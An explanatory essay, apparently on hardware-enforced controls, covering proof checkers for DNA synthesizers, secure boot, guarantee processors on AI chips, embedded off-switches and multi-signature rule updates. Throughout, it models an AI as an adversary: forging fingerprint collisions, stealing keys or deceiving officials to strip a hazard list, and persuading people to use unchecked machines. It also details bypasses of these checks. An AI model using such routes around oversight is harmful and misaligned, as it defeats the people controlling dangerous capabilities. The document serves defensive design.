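The signed verdict identifies the program by its fingerprint, which has to be long because the AI writes the program. The AI could make many variants of a safe program and a dangerous one by changing data that the programs never use, then look for a safe variant and a dangerous variant with the same fingerprint. It would need a proof only for the safe one, because the verdict would match both. With an $n$-bit fingerprint, this takes about $2^{n/2}$ variants of each program. For 64 bits that is about four billion, which an ordinary server can handle. For 256 bits it is about $3 \times 10^{38}$, which is infeasible unless the fingerprint function has a weakness.

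The firmware that compares the fingerprints must itself be genuine. Secure boot provides for this by having each piece of software check the next before starting it:

1. When the synthesizer powers up, its processor runs a small program that the manufacturer fixed in the chip and nobody can rewrite.
2. This program checks the signature on the firmware and compares the firmware's version number with a number in protected memory. If the signature is wrong or the version is too old, the synthesizer stops.
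3. The firmware copies the submitted program $P$ into memory that no other chip can write to, and only then computes the fingerprint of that copy.
4. It confirms that the checker signed this fingerprint under the current version of the specification.
5. It makes the memory read-only and starts $P$.

The sequence in step 3 prevents an attacker from swapping the program after the check. The fingerprint also has to cover everything the proof treated as fixed, such as a settings file. It doesn't have to cover customers' orders, because the proof holds for every order. Finally, $P$ must not be able to bring in new code while it runs. Many processors can enforce this by letting a program write to an area of memory or run code from it, but never both.

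In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out that secure boot does not fully withstand physical attacks. In the most common one, an attacker replaces the firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage during the signature check so that the check wrongly succeeds. Repeating the check helps here too, but a synthesizer in a hostile laboratory would also need an enclosure around the processor that runs the firmware.

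### Making the machine need an acceptance

Designers can go further and withhold something the synthesizer needs, such as a decryption key. The synthesizer could store the calibration data for its pumps in encrypted form, and the checker would release the key only after accepting a program. However, an attacker needs to obtain the decrypted data only once. Petrie and Aarne raise this problem for AI chips that depend on encrypted firmware, where one dishonest employee of the manufacturer could leak a copy that unlocks every chip. Calibration data that fits only one synthesizer would limit the damage, but that synthesizer's owner could still keep a copy after the first accepted run.

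Electrical power is harder to save for later. The checker could send a signal that holds the pumps' power switch closed while an accepted program runs, so the pumps stop whenever the signal stops. But anyone who can reach the wires on both sides of the switch can connect them and bypass the checker.

The third option is to send every valve command through a circuit that forwards only those from the accepted program. This also blocks commands from the service port, as long as they have to pass through the same circuit. The circuit is more complicated than a switch, and its wires to the valves still need protection.

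### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most developed engineering proposal of this kind is for AI chips. ARIA commissioned a three-part report on it, based on a concept by David Dalrymple. The first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), describes a sealed enclosure that holds an AI chip and a small "guarantee processor". All data to or from the chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can sign statements about the chip's work or block work that breaks a rule, such as a limit on how much computing can go into a single AI model. The guarantee processor mostly examines what the chip is doing, whereas the checker at the synthesizer examines a program and a proof before anything runs.

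Software alone could do part of this job. Secure enclaves can already sign records of which programs an AI chip has run. But Petrie and Aarne note that a developer can run other software that keeps no records, so this method can verify compliance but can't enforce it. A checker that advises the laboratory's computer has the same weakness.

Enforcement also requires more of the enclosure. Erasing the checker's key is enough to keep the synthesizer idle, but an AI chip doesn't need a key to multiply numbers, so an owner who destroyed the guarantee processor could be left with an unrestricted chip. Petrie and Aarne therefore want an intrusion to disable the chip permanently. A large capacitor could apply a destructive voltage to it, or the chip could contain thousands of tiny one-way connections that ruin it when they close. They also mention nanothermite, which produces intense heat, as a more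 experimental option. If the device only has to verify past use, a seal that shows tampering is enough, provided somebody inspects it.

The part that sits on the data path is the interlock. It encrypts whatever leaves the enclosure, so only approved devices can read it, and it can treat the AI chip as a black box. The main cost is speed. Petrie and Aarne assume about 75 operations to encrypt and authenticate one byte. Nvidia's H100 chip exchanges up to 900 billion bytes a second with its neighbours and performs about $1.98 \times 10^{15}$ simple operations a second. Encrypting all this traffic would therefore take work equal to

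$$\frac{900 \times 10^9 \times 75}{1.98 \times 10^{15}} \approx 3\%$$

of the chip's capacity. For traffic between the chip and its memory the figure is about 11%, and for the slower connection to the wider network about 0.5%. This is one reason to put the interlock in the network card. Data-centre operators can also replace that card with one from another maker. The disadvantage is that a network card doesn't see everything the chip does. It can ask to read the chip's memory, but the request passes through other components, which a sophisticated attacker might use to return false data.

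### Counting the work behind a model

Petrie and Aarne work out one rule in detail, a limit on the number of operations that contribute to a model. Thousands of chips share the work, so each chip has to send the count along with the data. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000, which already includes A's 2,000, to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although only 3,000 operations took place.

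Each interlock therefore keeps a separate count $c_i$ for every chip $i$ that contributed to its data, and sends the whole list with everything it transmits. When another list arrives with counts $c'_i$, it keeps the larger number for each chip:

$$c_i \leftarrow \max(c_i,\, c'_i), \qquad \text{total} = \sum_i c_i$$

In the example, the list has 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the right total. A list for a million chips takes about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes such chips routinely exchange.

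A developer could still save a partly trained model, bring it back disguised as training data and restart the operation count from zero. To prevent this, the interlock could accept large amounts of outside data only if an auditor has inspected it or can confirm that it is at least three months old. If the limit were $10^{26}$ operations, reaching $10^{27}$ would take ten runs, with a three-month wait between runs.

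### Time, cost and what exists

Petrie and Aarne think that a project costing $10 million to $100 million could produce a working version. Their estimates for its parts add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining them. Designing the guarantee processor is the most uncertain item, at 10 to 40 person-years. A tamper-evident enclosure would take 2 to 10 person-years because it would adapt existing methods.

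If the parts fit existing AI servers easily, deployment could follow within two to four years. If chip designers have to build them in, Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years before the new chips displace the old ones in frontier AI development. They wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027, so even the faster route left almost no room for delay. The prototype they mention takes detailed measurements of a chip's power use and is far from the full design.

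Petrie and Aarne, two of the proposal's designers, believe that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures. Dalrymple originally imagined chips that would enforce agreed rules by themselves, so no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, consider this infeasible for early versions because nobody could justify so much trust in an untested device. Inspectors would need to visit the chips, and therefore to know where they are.

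They add that many harmful uses look the same as harmless ones from inside a chip. A program that searches for security flaws does the same calculations whether its user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. The synthesizer's rule avoids this problem because it concerns which sequence the program returns, not why someone wants it.

### Thousands of locks in one chip

A single guarantee processor gives an attacker only one component to defeat. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each AI chip. Each block performs a minor but essential function, such as sending data left or right, only while it has a valid licence.

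To get a licence, the block generates a random 128-bit number, which the chip's owner passes to the licensing authority. The authority signs a licence valid only for that number. The block checks the signature with a public key wired into its circuit, then adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance. Each operation uses up one unit, and the block stops working when the allowance reaches zero. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers up. The block therefore stops without needing a "stop" command, which might never reach a stolen chip in a shielded building.

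A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The blocks also contain no secret to steal, since they hold only a public key. An attacker who wants to edit the circuits has to do so many times without damaging the functions they control. If each edit succeeds with probability 99.9%, independently of the others, the chance of getting all 10,000 right is

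$$0.999^{10000} \approx 0.00005.$$

This calculation covers only attacks on one block at a time. A mistake in the shared design or theft of the authority's signing key could open every block at once. Petrie therefore recommends several designs, some using different kinds of cryptography and others using none.

In the version without cryptography, a block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authority and asks for 50 of them, chosen at random, for each monthly licence. After 100 licences, an attacker who recorded them all knows at most half of the secret. He would then have to guess about 25 of the next 50 bits, which Petrie estimates would take about a year at one guess per second. This is too optimistic if the block asks for a new selection after every wrong guess. The attacker knows half of the bits and guesses half of the others correctly, so each bit in his answer is right with probability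 3/4. The whole answer is right with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^{50} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}800{,}000},$$

and he would succeed after about three weeks on average. He gains from the occasional request that happens to include mostly bits he knows. Designers could fix this by asking for more bits each time, with a larger secret to draw them from.

Security blocks lock a chip that lacks a licence, but they don't check what the chip computes. Petrie suggests that later versions could license particular workloads. Designers could put a similar lock in the circuit behind each valve of a synthesizer. It would protect less than a lock in a chip, because a technician can replace a valve's circuit with an ordinary one, but nobody can replace a few thousand transistors in the middle of a processor.

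### Guarded rooms instead of trusted chips

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers how two rival states could check each other's AI data centres without relying on chips that both trust. Each state assumes that any chip the other supplies may contain a trojan. Cankaya notes that arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust for nuclear inspections, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

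In this design, devices on the data centre's network cables compute fingerprints of all traffic. Both states receive the fingerprints, while the data stays with the data centre's owner. Later, the other state picks some fingerprints at random, and the owner must supply the matching data inside an isolated room in the data centre. There, each state's equipment reruns the computation and checks whether it followed the rules. A result leaves the room only if both states' equipment produces it.

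Rerunning AI models takes fast, complicated computers that are too large to verify, so Cankaya wants small devices to handle simple security tasks such as comparing results and checking signatures. The parts that both sides must trust contain no digital logic. One is an optical splitter, which sends the same light down two fibres so that each side sees exactly what the other side's devices send. The splitter is essentially fused glass, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. Guards and cameras ensure that nobody moves a cable.

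The system detects violations but doesn't block them. If a fraction $f$ of a data centre's work breaks the rules and inspectors check $k$ random samples, they find at least one violation with probability

$$1 - (1-f)^k.$$

For $f = 0.1\%$ and $k = 3{,}000$, this is about 95%. Cankaya argues that this can deter a state that wants to cheat secretly, because a single failure is enough to get it caught.

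This reasoning does not carry over to the synthesizer. If one order in 10,000 is for a pathogen and inspectors check 1% of orders, they will miss it 99% of the time. Even if they find it, the DNA already exists. An AI might also care much less than a state about the consequences of being caught. The synthesizer needs a device that acts before the DNA is made, though its designers could still borrow the one-way optical links, the guards and the separation of fast machines from small trusted ones.

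Cankaya presents the design as a draft for others to criticise. The goal is to add less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, to the cost of the monitored hardware, and to install the system within weeks or months using parts already on the market. Some pieces are further along than others. For example, the data centre's owner must either store all network traffic or be able to reproduce it bit for bit. Cankaya reports that researchers have demonstrated such reproduction across several machines in unpublished work.

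### Changing the rules without letting an attacker in

A specification that nobody can change will become outdated as biologists identify new hazards. But if one official can change it with one key, an AI that steals the key or deceives the official can empty the specification's hazard list. The checker will then accept a program that makes a pathogen, because the program meets the altered specification.

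Petrie and Aarne propose that a device accept an update only if at least $k$ of $n$ approved parties have signed it. Their procedure counts each signer once, even if that party signs several times. An attacker needs $k$ keys to forge an update, while $n-k+1$ parties can block one by refusing to sign. With five parties and $k=3$, both numbers are three. Requiring all five signatures makes forgery much harder, but lets any one party block a necessary correction.

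An attacker could also reinstall an old hazard list, whose signatures are still valid. To prevent this, the checker has to store the list's latest version number where nobody can reduce it, and reject any list with a lower number. This doesn't help if the attacker keeps the newest update from reaching the checker. Petrie and Aarne suggest licences that expire and specify a minimum version, so that a device without the latest rules eventually stops. If a licence lasts three months, an owner can delay an update by up to three months. Shorter licences reduce the delay but mean more work for the owner.

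Expiry could let one party shut down every device by refusing to sign anything. In the report's third part, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie propose letting a smaller group extend the current rules. But that group could publicly approve stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own use. A partial remedy is to keep each party's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

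All of these are rules about changing rules, which is the job that Tegmark and Omohundro gave to their provable meta-contracts. For a hazard list, such a rule can be precise. Let $H_v$ be the list in version $v$. A checker could accept an update with two signatures if

$$H_v \subseteq H_{v+1}$$

and the rest of the specification is unchanged, and demand four signatures for any other update. Experts could then add a pathogen quickly, while removing one would take broad agreement. The proof checker can easily confirm that the new list contains the old one. An attacker with two keys could still add harmless sequences and stop legitimate work, but could not get a dangerous program accepted this way.

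Aarne and Petrie discuss a similar ratchet in the opposite direction, which lets rules become only more permissive, to protect the owners of AI chips from future abuse. They consider other restrictions much harder to write. For example, a rule that no update may put a particular country at a disadvantage has no obvious technical definition.

The meta-contract needs protection too. If a vote can change the voting rules, an attacker who wins one vote can lower the threshold for every later one. The lowest level therefore needs a rule that no update can alter, and Petrie and colleagues warn that its programmers would have to get it right the first time. This is a good reason to make that level very small, perhaps just the signature count and the version check, and to prove it correct before anyone installs it.

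### Correct verdicts on false readings

Some rules depend on the state of the physical world, which a checker can monitor only through sensors. For example, a laboratory may require that two doors never be open together. A control program might provably open the second door only when the sensor on the first reads "closed". If someone tapes a magnet to that sensor, it always reads "closed". The program can then open the second door while the first is open, and the proof is still valid because it covers only the sensor's readings.

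Each sensor could sign its readings, together with a random number that the checker has just sent. This would stop an AI on the network from inventing readings or replaying old ones, but it would not stop the person with the magnet. Adding a sensor that works differently, such as one that measures air pressure between the doors, helps because an attacker then has to make both sensors give false readings that agree. Petrie and Aarne recommend the same approach for AI chips, where a guarantee processor could compare the chip's reported work with its network traffic and power use.

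With a computation, the guarantee processor can also test a report by repeating part of the work. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be powerful enough to recheck about 1/192 of the work of one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If it picks results at random, a chip that falsifies one result will probably escape. If the chip falsifies 1,000, the probability that it escapes every check is

$$\left(\tfrac{191}{192}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.5\%.$$

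A door has no equivalent test, because nobody can calculate from other data whether it is open.

The checker's clock is also a sensor, and an attacker who slows it down can make an expired licence appear valid and keep the checker applying old rules. The clock therefore belongs inside the enclosure with its own battery. A designer could count the processor's cycles instead of measuring time, but Petrie and Aarne point out that an owner could then leave a chip idle and save its permitted cycles for later.

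The hazard-list rule needs no sensor readings, and designers should prefer such rules where possible. If a rule does need sensor readings, the specification should state how large each sensor's error can be, and the program should not act when readings conflict.

### Machines that have no checker

Critics can object that an AI blocked at one machine will look for another. For example, it may persuade someone in another laboratory to use a synthesizer without a checker.

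Petrie and colleagues accept a version of this objection for AI chips. They expect that determined people will always be able to get some computing power outside the system, so it could govern only the most powerful AI models. They reply that these models need large numbers of specialised chips, which only a few factories make. Governments could monitor the factories and register the chips. Models trained on governed chips could also stay encrypted whenever they leave an enclosure, so that only other governed chips could run them.

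Older chips would also make up a smaller share of total computing power over time. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips grows 2.3-fold each year. If that continued for three years, and every new chip had a guarantee processor, the chips that existed at the start would make up at most $1/2.3^3 \approx 8\%$ of the total. But the old chips would be no less capable than before, and Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that as methods improve, people will be able to do dangerous things with less computing power.

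The reply is even weaker for synthesizers, because a single ungoverned machine, rather than thousands, may be enough to make a pathogen. A checker is still worth installing, since it closes the easiest route and forces an AI to find a willing or deceived person with a suitable machine. Any law to close the remaining routes would have to cover synthesizers already sold.

### The people who hold the keys

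The other objection is that whoever decides which programs run on every synthesizer, or which models run on every AI chip, can use that power against competitors or political opponents. Chips that depend on the authority's signing key are also vulnerable to its loss. Petrie warns that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the key would permanently disable them all.

Aarne and Petrie agree that a worldwide system would have significant potential for abuse. They suggest requiring several states to approve each rule, and putting enforcement only in specialised AI chips, never in personal devices. They also describe a set of permissions that no update could remove, such as running small computations or models that an authority has already approved. They add that a system that only verifies claims gives governments no new way to stop anyone's work.

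Multiple signatures help less if the signatories work together. A majority could approve a rule that slows down a type of chip used mainly by one rival country. If every major state has a veto, one of them could secretly break the restrictions on its own chips and then refuse to sign updates for everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility might lead some states to reject binding rules altogether. They finally reply that governments convinced that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons will impose controls anyway, and that this system could make those controls more private and easier to inspect. If they are right, that is a reason to choose this system over cruder controls, but it doesn't make the signatories' power over the chips any safer.

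A checker for synthesizers would concentrate much less power, because its rules concern only which sequences a machine can build. The holders of its keys could still block a competitor's research by adding harmless sequences to the hazard list. To limit this, the meta-contract could make every addition public and have it expire after a few months unless a larger group confirms it. But an attacker could then get a real pathogen removed from the list by persuading enough of that group not to confirm it.
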